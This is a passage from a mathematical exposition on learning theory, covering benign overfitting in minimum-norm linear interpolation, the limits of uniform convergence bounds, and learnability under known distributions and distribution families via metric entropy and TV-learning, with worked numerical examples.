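r_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …) / v_{k+1}

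R_k = (v_{k+1} + v_{k+2} + …)² / (v_{k+1}² + v_{k+2}² + …)

Both count how many directions effectively share the remaining variance. If m directions are left and all have the same variance, both equal m. If one direction dominates, both are close to 1.

Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The learner estimates the k* strongest directions much as ordinary regression would, and hides the noise in the others. As long as k* is below a certain fraction of n, the noise adds, up to constant factors above and below,

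σ² × ( k*/n + n/R_{k*} )

to the expected loss. Overfitting is benign if k*/n, n/R_{k*} and r₀/n all tend to zero, where the last condition keeps the finite sample from distorting the signal. In the running example k* is 10 and R₁₀ is a million, so the formula gives 0.010 + 0.001, in line with the direct calculation.

Fitting the noise without adding much loss therefore requires far more weak directions than examples. Zhou and colleagues calculated that with p Gaussian coordinates, even the best interpolator, chosen with full knowledge of w* and Σ, has an expected loss of σ²(p − 1)/(p − 1 − n). With twice as many coordinates as examples, that is about 2σ².

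For a single learning curve, where the distribution stays fixed as n grows, benign overfitting is a borderline case. Bartlett and colleagues consider variances of the form v_k = 1/(k^α · ln^β(k + 1)) in infinitely many dimensions, and overfitting is benign only if α = 1 and β > 1. For these variances, the formula gives an excess loss of order 1/ln n, so halving the loss requires squaring the sample size, for example from a thousand examples to a million. Benign overfitting is less of a borderline case when the dimension is finite and grows with n. Bartlett and colleagues also consider variances that fall exponentially, with the same small variance added to each of p directions. Overfitting is then benign exactly when p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, but not exponentially small.

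### Bounds over a norm ball and over typical outputs

The argument so far has not used uniform convergence. Because the training loss E(ŵ) is 0, the generalisation gap of ŵ equals its true loss. To show that ŵ works, a uniform convergence bound on this gap would therefore have to approach σ² exactly.

The natural first attempt, a bound over all weight vectors no longer than ŵ, fails because the expected value of the largest |T(w) − E(w)| over this ball tends to infinity, as Zhou and colleagues proved. The squared length of ŵ is about σ²n/λ plus the squared length of w*, which comes to 34 in the example, and it grows with n because ŵ has to fit more noise. In the proof, they choose w so that w − w* points in the direction where Σ and the sample covariance differ most. That difference shrinks only like √(λ/n), while the squared length allowed grows like n/λ, so the gap grows like √(n/λ).

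One can build such a hypothesis by putting a weight a on a signal direction that w* doesn't use, then adding junk weights that cancel a fraction s of the resulting mistake on each training example. The squared length is a² + s²a²n/λ. With s = √(λ/n), about 0.17, the two terms are equal and a² can be 17. The mistake adds 17 to the true loss but only 17 × (1 − s)², or 11.6, to the empirical loss, so the gap is about 5.4. With 100,000 examples and enough junk coordinates, the same construction gives a gap of about 57, even though the loss of ŵ is then closer to 1. Because the true loss is larger than the empirical loss, one-sided bounds over the ball fail as well. Zhou and colleagues expected this but proved only the two-sided statement.

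Using a smaller set of hypotheses helps only partly, because the two-sided gap is at least 3σ² in the limit even if the set contains only the outputs on typical samples. The proof negates the junk coordinates, as Nagarajan and Kolter negated the noise for their classifier. If we leave out the signal for simplicity, the labels are pure noise. An interpolator trained on the negated inputs then predicts −y on an original training input with label y, so its average loss on the original sample is the average of (2y)², or 4σ², while its true loss is close to σ². The theorem covers many interpolators besides ŵ, including those that minimise the sum of the absolute weights. As with the classifier, the hypothesis does worse on the sample than on new data, so the theorem doesn't apply to one-sided bounds.

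### What the fitted weights cannot reveal

Bartlett and Long look for an obstacle to performance guarantees that applies however the guarantees are proved. They consider any formula ε(h, n, δ) that takes the fitted weights h, the sample size n and the confidence parameter δ, and returns an upper bound on the excess loss over the best possible predictor. The bound must hold with probability 1 − δ for every light-tailed distribution of a given scale. They also impose a mild condition that the bound grows by no more than a constant factor when h stays the same and the sample size at most doubles.

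For every such formula, there are distributions with Gaussian inputs on which the excess loss of ŵ is at most a constant times 1/√n, with high probability, while the formula exceeds a fixed positive constant at least half the time. For small δ, this happens at all but a small fraction of sample sizes.

The proof disguises a bad problem as a good one:

1. Take a distribution with one strong direction and about n² weak ones, on which ŵ does well.
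2. Draw 2n inputs from it and let Q be the uniform distribution over just those points, with noisy labels as before. A sample of about 1.39n draws from Q contains roughly half of the points, and about 35% of all the points appear in it exactly once. At those, ŵ reproduces a single noisy label, so its expected loss on a new label is twice the noise variance instead of once. Its excess loss on Q is therefore at least 0.35 times the noise variance.
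3. If an input appears several times with different labels, the minimum-norm solution depends only on their average. Merge the repeats, which leaves about n distinct inputs with averaged labels.
4. Let P have the original Gaussian inputs, with labels that are averages of the same random number of noisy draws. A sample from P now looks exactly like a merged sample from Q.

The fitted weights have the same distribution in both cases. A formula that is valid for Q must return at least a constant, so it also returns at least a constant for P, where the excess loss is almost zero. The growth condition is needed because the sample from Q has 1.39n examples before merging, while the sample from P has only n.

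Benign overfitting thus depends on test inputs almost never coinciding with training inputs, and the weights alone carry no information about that.

### Bounds over interpolators only

The hypothesis with a gap of 5.4 had an empirical loss of more than 12, and the one trained on negated inputs had an empirical loss of 4σ². Neither fits the sample, so a proof about ŵ need not cover them. Zhou and colleagues suggested bounding T(w) only over the w that have length at most some B and E(w) = 0. This is a weaker form of uniform convergence, because the set of w depends on the sample. Valiant had already used this form in the realizable setting, but here no hypothesis has a true loss of zero.

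Any interpolator differs from ŵ by a vector that predicts zero on all the training inputs. If that vector puts a weight of a on a signal coordinate, its junk weights have to cancel the effect completely on every training example, at a cost of a²n/λ in squared length. Only a share of about λ/n of any extra length can therefore do damage. Zhou and colleagues call this share κ and show that the largest true loss is, up to a remainder that vanishes here,

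T(ŵ) + κ × ( B² − ‖ŵ‖² )

With κ = λ/n, ‖ŵ‖² = σ²n/λ and B = α‖ŵ‖, this comes to α²σ². An interpolator whose norm is 10% above the minimum therefore has a true loss of at most 1.21σ² in the limit. This guarantee requires both a low norm and a perfect fit, since neither is enough alone.

At α = 1 the set contains only ŵ, so the formula just returns the loss of ŵ. A proof that ŵ works needs a bound in terms of B, and then a separate estimate of how long ŵ is. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, supplied both for Gaussian inputs with any covariance. They proved that, with high probability, every interpolator of length at most B satisfies

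T(w) ≤ (1 + γ) × B² Tr(Σ) / n

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the inputs and γ tends to zero. The proof uses the Gaussian minmax theorem, which lets them replace the whole random matrix of inputs with two random vectors. The requirement that w fit all n examples then reduces to roughly n·T(w) ≤ (g·(w − w*))², where g is a random vector with the same distribution as an input. For long w, the right-hand side is at most about B² times the squared length of g, which is close to Tr(Σ).

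They also showed that if the variance is spread over enough weak directions, the squared length of ŵ is about σ²n/Tr(Σ). Multiplying gives

( σ²n / Tr(Σ) ) × Tr(Σ) / n = σ²

In the running example, B² is 34 and Tr(Σ) is 40, so the bound without γ is 1.36. A refined version excludes the ten strong directions and uses only the junk variance of 30, which gives 1.02. The actual loss is 1.011.

Learning theorists normally ignore constant factors, because doubling a gap that tends to zero doesn't change its limit. Here the gap tends to σ², so a bound of 2B²Tr(Σ)/n would tend to 2σ² and allow an excess loss of σ² at every sample size. In the example, that guarantee is no better than always predicting zero, which has a loss of σ² + ‖w*‖² = 2. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari published a general bound of this form in 2010, but Zhou and colleagues note that its leading factor was 200,000 log³(n).

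Uniform convergence over interpolators can therefore explain why ŵ approaches the best possible loss, but it explains less well how fast this happens. With λ fixed and plenty of junk coordinates, the excess loss falls like 1/n. The guaranteed bound on it falls only like 1/√n, because the correction γ contains the square root of k/n, where k is the number of strong directions set aside. The proven constant in γ is also large, up to 66, and with that value the theorem would apply to the running example only once n reaches about 100,000. Koehler and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their rate are slightly worse than what Bartlett and colleagues had obtained directly, and say that their main aim was to show what uniform convergence can do.

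This does not contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem, which covers formulas that bound the excess loss without using the empirical loss or σ². Koehler and colleagues bound the loss itself, and only for hypotheses that fit the sample. Knowing that a hypothesis fits the sample is enough to distinguish the two distributions in Bartlett and Long's proof. On P the empirical loss is zero, but on Q some inputs have several conflicting labels, which no function can fit, and the empirical loss is about 0.28 times the noise variance. The bound of Koehler and colleagues also uses Tr(Σ) and assumes Gaussian inputs, and this assumption already excludes Q.

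### Surrogate predictors

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, kept the ordinary two-sided condition but applied it to a different predictor. Let h be what the algorithm returns and g any surrogate, possibly a randomised one. Then

T(h) − E(h) = [T(h) − T(g)] + [T(g) − E(g)] + [E(g) − E(h)]

Only the middle bracket requires uniform convergence, and only over the surrogates.

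For regression, they choose the minimum-norm interpolator that the same inputs would give if the labels had no noise. Nobody could compute it in practice, but it only has to exist in the proof. In the running example the three brackets have these expected values:

| Term | What it measures | Value |
|---|---|---|
| T(h) − T(g) | harm from fitting the noise | 0.010 |
| T(g) − E(g) | gap of the surrogate | 0.001 |
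| E(g) − E(h) | noise that the surrogate leaves unfitted | 1.000 |

Negrea and colleagues proved that the surrogates' largest gap tends to zero whenever the covariance is benign, as Bartlett and colleagues define it. They first claimed this under weaker conditions, but corrected the claim after Alexander Tsigler found an error. In their view, Bartlett and colleagues had already been using this surrogate without naming it.

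The table also shows how little uniform convergence contributes. The direct calculation with effective ranks proves the surprising result in the first row, that fitting the noise does almost no harm. Koehler and colleagues add that the surrogate argument doesn't show that low norm is the reason for success, and can't be used to predict how other interpolators behave.

Classification data may have no label noise to remove, so Negrea and colleagues build the surrogate by randomizing part of the training data instead. In their example, the inputs are strings of 2d random bits and the label depends on whether more than half of the bits are ones. The learner misclassifies only the inputs produced by flipping every bit of a training input. Its true error is therefore negligible, but its error on the flipped sample is 100%, as with Nagarajan and Kolter's artificial learner. For each prediction,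 the surrogate redraws the first k bits of every training input at random and recomputes the labels. It then errs on a given flipped input only if the redrawn bits match the original ones, which has a probability of about 2^−k. Its average true error is the same as the original learner's.

With 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, Negrea and colleagues' bound on the original learner's gap is about 1.4% if the surrogate discards 20 bits of each example and about 0.001% if it discards 30. So two-sided uniform convergence failed because of a small amount of detail about each training point. The example does little to show the method's value, though, since a one-line argument shows that the learner errs on at most 1,000 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Negrea and colleagues also warn that the decomposition can become circular. A surrogate that discards everything is a single fixed object, so uniform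 convergence holds trivially for it and the equation reduces to the gap being equal to itself.

### How loose the bounds are for random features

Yang, Bai and Mei (2021), in *Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models*, measured the looseness in a model closer to a neural network, with one hidden layer of fixed random weights and trained output weights. They let the input dimension d, the number of hidden units and the sample size n grow in proportion, and derived formulas for three quantities: the largest gap over a norm ball, the largest true loss over the interpolators in that ball, and the true loss of the minimum-norm interpolator. The ball's squared radius was α times the squared norm of the minimum-norm interpolator, with α = 1.5 in their plots. The table shows how each quantity depends on m = n/d when the hidden layer is very wide. For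 noisy labels, it gives the excess over the noise variance.

| Quantity | Noisy labels | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| Bound over the norm ball | grows like m^0.5 | falls like m^−0.5 |
| Bound over interpolators in the ball | stays constant | falls like 1/m |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | falls like 1/m | falls like 1/m² |

Yang and colleagues proved the formulas under two technical assumptions about random matrices and obtained the exponents from numerical values of the formulas. All three quantities change at the same rate as hidden units are added, so the bounds get that dependence right. But both bounds have the wrong dependence on sample size in every case, even without noise, where they do tend to zero.

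In the middle row, α stays at 1.5, so the ball always contains interpolators that are longer than necessary. Koehler and colleagues replied that a constant excess is expected in that case, so the row need not mean that restricting attention to interpolators isn't enough. The formula of Zhou and colleagues supports them, because in it the extra length adds κ(α − 1)‖ŵ‖² to the loss. Yang and colleagues found that ‖ŵ‖² grows in proportion to m with noise, and it stays bounded without noise. If κ falls like 1/m, the extra loss is constant with noise and falls like 1/m without it, which matches both entries. The looseness then arises because the worst hypotheses in the ball really do have higher loss, and it disappears as α approaches 1.

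That preserves the principle but makes the bound hard to use for learning rates. Proving an excess loss of order 1/m with noisy labels would require knowing the squared length of the solution to within a relative error of about 1/m. Few training methods outside linear regression have solutions whose length is known that precisely.

### Other losses and data that are not Gaussian

*Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) gives a bound for predictors with any empirical loss, not just those that fit perfectly. It covers near-interpolators, ridge regression and LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights, but it still assumes Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues had guessed that their earlier bound would also hold for other data. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) shows something similar for the effective-rank conditions, using the same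 ranks with a much weaker assumption on the inputs.

The guess was too optimistic for the norm bound. *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss* (2023) covers losses, such as squared loss, whose square root changes at a limited rate, and includes a counterexample with non-Gaussian inputs in which the signal coordinates set the scale of the junk. Suppose that they multiply the junk vector by a factor h, where h² is 1 or 3 with equal probability, and that the label is pure noise with variance h⁴, which is 1 or 9. Predictions on fresh inputs are close to zero, so the true loss of ŵ is the average noise variance, 5. Fitting a label y adds y²/(h²λ) to the squared length of ŵ, which averages 2/λ, and the average squared length of the junk vector is 2λ. The Gaussian formula multiplies these two averages and gives 4, which is too low. It fails because the noisiest examples have the longest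 junk vectors, so fitting them adds less to the squared length of ŵ, relative to y², and that length understates the noise. With Gaussian junk of the same covariance, all junk vectors would have nearly the same length and the formula would correctly give 5.

The choice of norm also matters. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, study interpolators that minimise the ℓ_p norm, (|w₁|^p + |w₂|^p + …)^(1/p), which is ordinary length when p = 2. They were interested in optimisers such as Adam, which in some regimes selects the solution whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible (p = ∞). They proved that benign overfitting occurs for every p above 1 if the coordinates are independent and light-tailed, there are few signal coordinates, and the junk coordinates satisfy conditions that depend on p. For p = 2, the total junk variance must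 be much smaller than n, and n must be much smaller than the number of junk coordinates. The running example meets these conditions, with a total junk variance of 30, n = 1,000 and 1,000,000 junk coordinates. For p = ∞, the total junk variance times the number of junk coordinates must be much smaller than n. That product is 30 million in the running example, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

Their proof analyses the interpolator directly, without using uniform convergence. The smallest norm of junk weights that can fit a list of residuals is nearly proportional to the list's Euclidean length, whichever of these norms the learner minimises. The learner therefore does something close to least squares on the signal coordinates, as in the junk-features model.

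This fails for p = 1. Koehler and colleagues had used their bound to show that the minimum-ℓ₁ interpolator can approach the best possible loss with Gaussian inputs, provided the number of coordinates grows faster than exponentially in n. Barzilai and Shamir proved that if each coordinate instead has a fixed size and a random sign, the interpolator's excess loss can grow at least like σ² log n. When there are so many random-sign coordinates that every pattern of signs across the sample occurs in one of them, the ℓ₁ norm needed to fit the residuals depends only on the largest residual, whereas with a comparable number of Gaussian coordinates it depends on the sum of the squared residuals.

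These theorems cover models that are linear in their trained weights. Very wide networks are nearly linear in this way under some training conditions, and Bartlett and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that the resulting linear model can have the slowly falling variances and the large but finite dimension that benign overfitting requires. But their theorem didn't apply to networks, because it assumes that the inputs are built from independent components, and a network's features are not. In 2021, Koehler and colleagues also listed deep networks as a challenge for uniform convergence over interpolators.

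## Learning when the input distribution is known

The regression proofs assumed Gaussian inputs, but the learner never used this fact. Benedek and Itai studied what a learner can do when it knows the exact distribution of its inputs and only the labels are unknown. An engineer who tests a machine at settings picked by a random-number generator is in this position. Benedek and Itai presented their theory at a conference in 1988 and then in *Learnability with respect to fixed distributions* (1991).

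In this model, one hypothesis in the class H, the target, labels every input correctly. H is learnable under a distribution D if it meets the PAC requirement for D alone. The number of examples n needed for accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ may depend on D, but not on the target. The proof that learnability implies uniform convergence fails here because it requires choosing a hard distribution after fixing n, and D is now fixed before n.

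### One example is enough

The standard example adds one hypothesis to the class that separated one-sided from two-sided uniform convergence in the first section. The inputs are again drawn uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1. H contains every hypothesis that predicts 1 on a finite set of points and 0 everywhere else, and now also the hypothesis that predicts 1 on the whole interval.

A learner needs only one labelled example. If the label is 1, it predicts 1 everywhere, and otherwise it predicts 0 everywhere. When the target is the whole interval, the label is always 1, so the learner is always right. When the target is a finite set, a random input falls outside it with probability one, so the label is 0. The learner is then wrong only on the finite set, which has probability zero.

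Yet even one-sided uniform convergence fails at every sample size. When the target is the whole interval, the hypothesis that contains only the sampled points fits the sample perfectly but has a true error of 100%.

Some ERM rules also fail. A rule that always returns the set of positive sample points has zero empirical error on every sample, yet it never learns the whole interval. Another ERM rule, which returns the whole interval whenever it fits the sample, learns the class easily.

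Benedek and Itai remarked that they had found such cases, and Kulkarni (1989) gave this example in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* to support their remark. Later papers credit the example to Benedek and Itai. One of these papers, *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023), also gives the one-example learner.

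### The objection about sets of probability zero

Under the uniform distribution, a finite set and the empty set disagree with probability zero, so they are effectively the same hypothesis. One could group all hypotheses that disagree with probability zero and keep one representative of each group. If the representatives are the empty set and the whole interval, the class has two members, and uniform convergence holds by Hoeffding's inequality. Vidyasagar and Kulkarni showed in *Some contributions to fixed-distribution learning theory* (2000) that the choice of representatives can affect whether uniform convergence holds.

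Pestov (2011) makes a related point in *PAC learnability under non-atomic measures*. If no single input has positive probability, one can add to any class every version of its members altered on countably many points without affecting whether the class is learnable. So the example might show only that the definition of uniform convergence is sensitive to irrelevant detail.

A different class, H, answers the objection. For each whole number k ≥ 2, we divide the interval into k² equal cells, each including its left endpoint but not its right (the last cell includes both). H contains the empty set, the whole interval and, for every k, all unions of k of these k² cells. Each such union has probability k/k² = 1/k. Any two different members of H disagree on a set of positive probability, so no two can be grouped together.

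Suppose again that the target is the whole interval, and that k is at least n. The n sampled points lie in at most n cells, so some union of k cells covers them all. That union fits the sample perfectly, but its true error is 1 − 1/k. With 1,000 examples and k = 1,000, the error is 99.9%, and it approaches 100% as k grows.

Uniform convergence still fails if we choose different representatives, changing each member of H on a set of probability zero. Because H is countable, all the changed points together also have probability zero, so a random sample almost surely contains none of them.

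Pestov (2010), in *A note on sample complexity of learning binary output neural networks*, describes a similar countable class and uses a theorem that Talagrand proved in 1987 to explain why uniform convergence fails for it. By this theorem, uniform convergence fails for a known distribution exactly when there is a set A of positive probability such that, for every n, the class shatters almost every choice of n points from A. For the class of cells, A is the whole interval. Given any n distinct points and a large enough k, each point has a cell to itself, and for every subset of the points, some union of k cells contains that subset and none of the other points.

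### Metric entropy decides what is learnable

The class of cells is learnable nonetheless, because all but finitely many of its members are close to the empty set. Benedek and Itai's theorem generalizes this idea. The distance between two hypotheses is the probability that they disagree on an input drawn from D. An ε-cover of H is a set of hypotheses from H such that every member of H is within distance ε of at least one of them. The metric entropy N(ε) is the size of the smallest ε-cover. By the theorem, H is learnable under D exactly when N(ε) is finite for every ε above zero.

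The algorithm has two steps:

1. Before seeing any labels, use D to build an (ε/2)-cover with N(ε/2) members.
2. Draw the sample and return the member of the cover that makes the fewest mistakes on it.

In Kulkarni's statement of the theorem, this succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once

n ≥ (32/ε) × ln( N(ε/2)/δ )

Some member c of the cover is within ε/2 of the target, so its true error is at most ε/2. The algorithm can fail only if c has an empirical error above 3ε/4, or if a member with a true error above ε has an empirical error of 3ε/4 or less. Chernoff's inequality, which is sharper than Hoeffding's when errors are rare, bounds the probability of the first event by exp(−nε/24) and that of the second by exp(−nε/32) for each member with a true error above ε. There are at most N(ε/2) such events, so the algorithm fails with probability at most N(ε/2)·exp(−nε/32). Setting this bound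 equal to δ gives the formula.

For the converse, suppose that no finite set of hypotheses covers H at distance 2ε. Then for any M we can pick M hypotheses that are more than 2ε apart from each other, by repeatedly adding one that is more than 2ε from those already chosen. Suppose the target is drawn uniformly at random from these M. Once the n inputs are fixed, at most 2ⁿ label patterns are possible, so the learner has at most 2ⁿ possible outputs. Each output is within ε of at most one of the M hypotheses, so the learner succeeds with probability at most 2ⁿ/M. Since M can be as large as we like, no sample size is enough. The same argument shows that when N(2ε) is finite, every learner needs at least log₂( (1 − δ)·N(2ε) ) examples.

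Knowing the distribution therefore doesn't make every class learnable. Kulkarni considers the sets of numbers whose j-th binary digit is 1, for each positive integer j. Under the uniform distribution, any two of these sets disagree on half of the inputs, so a class that contains them all has no finite cover at small distances. Pestov finds the same problem in a small neural network that Eduardo Sontag designed in 1992. It has a single adjustable weight w, and its output depends on the sign of cos(wx). Each time w doubles, the new rule disagrees with each earlier one on half of the inputs.

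Researchers still use covers in this way. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) reports that results for particular distributions are common in work on robustness and that several rely on covers. *Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (2026) uses ERM over a small cover as one step in building learners that should return the same hypothesis when rerun on fresh data.

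### A cover for an accuracy of 0.1

In the class of cells, every union with k ≥ 10 has probability at most 0.1, so it is within 0.1 of the empty set. The empty set, the whole interval and the unions with k from 2 to 9 therefore form a cover at distance 0.1.

| k | Cells | Unions of k cells | Probability of each union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 84 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 25 | 53,130 | 0.20 |
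| 7 | 49 | 86 million | 0.14 |
| 9 | 81 | 261 billion | 0.11 |
| 10 or more | 100 or more | infinitely many in total | at most 0.10 |

Including the values of k left out of the table, the cover has about 265 billion members. The general algorithm requires a cover at half the desired error, which means going up to k = 19. That cover has about 2 × 10³¹ members, and the formula gives about 24,000 examples for 10% error at 95% confidence.

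A more careful argument shows that far fewer examples are enough for this class. The learner returns any of the 265 billion listed hypotheses that fits the whole sample, or the empty set if none does. A listed hypothesis with a true error above 0.1 fits n examples with probability below 0.9ⁿ, so with 279 examples there is at least a 95% chance that no such hypothesis fits. If the target is on the list, at least one listed hypothesis fits, namely the target itself. If none fits, the target must be a union with k of at least 10, and the empty set is within 0.1 of it.

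A sample of 279 examples is small for a class of infinite VC dimension. But these figures don't include computing time, and searching 265 billion hypotheses one by one would be slow.

### How fast a known distribution lets error fall

Haussler proved in 1995 that, for a class of VC dimension d, N(ε) is at most (C/ε)ᵈ under any distribution, where C is a universal constant. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* uses this bound. Substituting it into the sample-size formula gives an error that falls like d/n up to a logarithmic factor, which is the distribution-free rate for the realizable setting. In *Learning by Distances* (1990), Ben-David, Itai and Kushilevitz showed that every class of finite VC dimension is learnable under any fixed distribution, without the technical conditions that earlier proofs had imposed on irregular classes.

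Learning is slower for the class of cells. The logarithm of its N(ε) grows like (1/ε)·ln(1/ε), so the formula guarantees an error of about √(ln n/n), up to a constant factor. No learner can do much better for all targets at once. Let k = √n, so that there are n cells in total, and suppose the target is a random union of k of them. About 37% of the cells contain none of the n examples, and the learner can't tell which of those belong to the target. Its best guess is that none do, which leaves an error of about 0.37/√n.

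For any fixed target, the learning curve can fall exponentially, as it did for some infinite classes in the section on learning curves. Suppose a learner tries the members of H in order of increasing k and returns the first one that fits the sample. It has only finitely many wrong members to rule out before it reaches the target.

Under other known distributions, learning can be arbitrarily slow. In distribution-free learning, a learnable class needs at most about d/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. Pestov proved that no similar bound holds when D is fixed. His result applies to any class that shatters every finite subset of some infinite set. For every increasing function f that grows at least linearly, there is a distribution under which the class is learnable but needs at least on the order of f(1/ε) examples for a sequence of ε values tending to zero. Benedek and Itai had already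 found a case of exponential growth.

A learner that knows the input distribution may still have to learn the labels of a great many separate inputs. Suppose that 10% of the probability is spread evenly over a billion points and that the class allows every labelling of them. If coin tosses decide the labels, the learner can only guess the labels of points it hasn't seen. To get its error below 1%, it must see more than 80% of the billion points, which takes about 16 billion examples.

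Pestov's construction puts all the probability on countably many points, and every class satisfies uniform convergence under such a distribution. Uniform convergence can therefore hold even when learning is arbitrarily slow. It can also fail completely when one example is enough to learn, so it is a poor guide to the learning rate for a known distribution. Metric entropy is a better guide, although the upper and lower bounds on the sample size can still differ by a factor of about 1/ε.

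### Uniform convergence over the cover

The proof that finite metric entropy is enough for learning still applies a union bound over every member of the cover. One could therefore defend uniform convergence as a sound principle that was mistakenly applied to all of H. In *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023), Hopkins, Kane and colleagues examine a version of this defence based on what they call uniform estimation. This requires accurate estimates of the true error of every hypothesis at once, but the estimates need not be the empirical errors.

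When D is known, a cover provides such estimates. The learner assigns each hypothesis to a member of an (ε/2)-cover within distance ε/2 of it, and uses that member's empirical error as the estimate for both. Their true errors differ by at most ε/2, so by Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, (2/ε²) × ln(2N(ε/2)/δ) examples make all the estimates accurate to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example with finite sets, the learner assigns the set of sampled points to the empty set. When the target is the whole interval, the empty set mislabels every example, so the estimate for the sampled set is 100%. This is its true error, although its empirical error is zero.

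Algorithm-dependent uniform convergence also holds for both learners. The one-example learner returns only "0 everywhere" or "1 everywhere", and with probability one the hypothesis it returns has zero true error and zero empirical error. The learner for the class of cells chooses from 265 billion hypotheses listed in advance. With 10,000 examples, we can be 95% confident that all their empirical errors are within 3.9 percentage points of their true errors.

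The opposite happened with the linear classifier trained by gradient descent. Its class has finite VC dimension, but with 1,000 examples the two-sided condition failed even over the hypotheses that training typically produces, and only changing the algorithm could have fixed this.

The repair is easy here because the theorem lets us choose a learner with few possible outputs. But building the list of outputs requires knowing D. Under a different distribution, the unions with k of 10 or more might not be close to the empty set. For instance, if the probability is concentrated on a few tiny intervals, a union of ten small cells could contain most of it, and the learner that ignores such unions would be wrong on most inputs.

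## Learning when only a family of input distributions is known

A learner that knows the input distribution D exactly can build a finite cover in advance. People rarely know D exactly, but they often know something about it, for instance that measurement errors are roughly bell-shaped with an unknown spread. In the distribution-family model, the learner knows a family of distributions that includes D, but not which member D is. As before, some hypothesis in H labels every input correctly. For each accuracy ε and confidence 1 − δ, a single number of examples must be enough for every member of the family and every target in H. A family with one member gives the model of the previous section, and the family of all distributions gives distribution-free learning.

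### The metric entropy conjecture

Benedek and Itai conjectured that metric entropy also determines what is learnable over a family, meaning that H is learnable whenever, for each ε, one finite bound on N(ε) holds for every distribution in the family. This condition is necessary because the minimum number of examples needed under a single distribution grows with the logarithm of its metric entropy. Without a common bound on the entropy, no single sample size is enough for every distribution.

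Kulkarni confirmed the conjecture for several kinds of family, including all mixtures of finitely many fixed distributions. Another is the family of all distributions whose probability for every event is within some fixed λ > 0 of the probability under a given distribution. However small λ is, H is learnable over that family only if its VC dimension is finite. A learner that knows the distribution of 99% of the inputs, but nothing about the other 1%, can therefore learn no more classes than one that knows nothing about the distribution. To get the error far enough below 1%, the learner has to do well on the unknown part too.

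Kulkarni also showed that if H is learnable over each of finitely many families, it is learnable over their union. The learner runs one algorithm per family and compares the resulting hypotheses on fresh examples. With infinitely many distributions, there may be infinitely many hypotheses to compare, and the union bound no longer helps. Kulkarni identified this as the main difficulty in proving the conjecture directly.

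### Small covers, but no learner

The difficulty turned out to be fatal. Dudley, Kulkarni and colleagues (1994), in *A Metric Entropy Bound is Not Sufficient for Learnability*, disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. Hopkins and colleagues later gave a construction in the same spirit, which goes as follows:

1. Each input is an infinite list of symbols, each of them 0, 1 or 2. The hypothesis f_j answers 1 if the j-th symbol is 0, and answers 0 otherwise.
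2. Under the distribution D_i, the i-th symbol is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each. Every other symbol is usually 2, but the j-th is 0 with probability p_j and 1 with probability p_j, where p_j = 1/log₂(j + 255). All symbols are independent.
3. H contains every f_j, and the family contains every D_i.

The probability p_j starts at 1/8 and falls towards zero extremely slowly. Under D_i, hypotheses far down the list, apart from f_i, almost always answer 0, so they are close to one another. Fewer than 800 hypotheses therefore cover the class at distance 0.1, whatever i is. But one of them has to be f_i, because it disagrees with every other hypothesis on half of the inputs, so no finite list covers the class under every D_i.

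Suppose the inputs come from D_i and the target is f_i. The learner has to find the position that has a 0 wherever the label is 1 and a 1 wherever the label is 0. A wrong position j matches all n labels in this way by chance with probability p_jⁿ. With five examples, we expect one wrong match among the first three million positions or so, and with ten examples, one among the first 3 × 10¹⁷. More examples only push the wrong matches further down the list. For any fixed n, the expected number of wrong matches over all positions is infinite, because the sum of p_jⁿ diverges when every power of a logarithm grows more slowly than j itself.

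Returning a rule outside H, such as a vote among the matching positions, does not help either. Suppose i is drawn at random from the first M positions, with probability proportional to p_i^(n+1). These weights exactly offset the higher frequency of chance matches early in the list. Given the sample and a fresh input, every position that matches the labels and does not show a 2 on the fresh input is then equally likely to be i. When M is large, about half of those positions show a 0 and half show a 1, so any prediction is wrong about half the time. No sample size therefore gets the error much below 50% for every i.

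### Estimating every error at once

Uniform estimation allows any estimator in place of the sample average. It is enough for learning over a family, since the learner can return the hypothesis with the lowest estimated error. Hopkins and colleagues asked what information about the inputs such an estimator needs. For classification, all that matters is how likely each pair of hypotheses is to disagree, so they use these probabilities to define TV-learning (after "total variation", a distance between distributions). Given unlabelled inputs drawn from a distribution D in the family, the learner must return a distribution D′, also in the family, such that, simultaneously for every pair of hypotheses, the probability that they disagree under D′ is within ε of the probability under D.

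If one bound on the metric entropy holds for every distribution in the family, TV-learning and uniform estimation are equivalent. To get uniform estimation from TV-learning, the learner finds D′ and builds a cover for it. D and D′ assign nearly the same probability to every set on which two hypotheses disagree, so this is also a cover under D. The learner can then use it to estimate the losses of all hypotheses, just as when D is known.

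The proof of the converse starts with a uniform estimator, which yields a learner. This learner is run on one set of inputs, once for each way that H can label them, and produces a finite list of hypotheses. With enough inputs, this list is probably a cover. The estimator then identifies the member of the list nearest to each hypothesis. Fresh unlabelled inputs give the distances between members, and the output is any distribution in the family that roughly reproduces these distances.

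The common bound is necessary even when TV-learning is trivial. With a single known distribution D, D′ can be D, but a class such as the binary-digit sets still has no finite cover and is not learnable.

When the family contains all distributions, the empirical error is a uniform estimator for every learnable class, so TV-learning is necessary for learning. For smaller families, neither TV-learning nor even a considerably weaker version of it is necessary.

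### Strong and weak TV-learning

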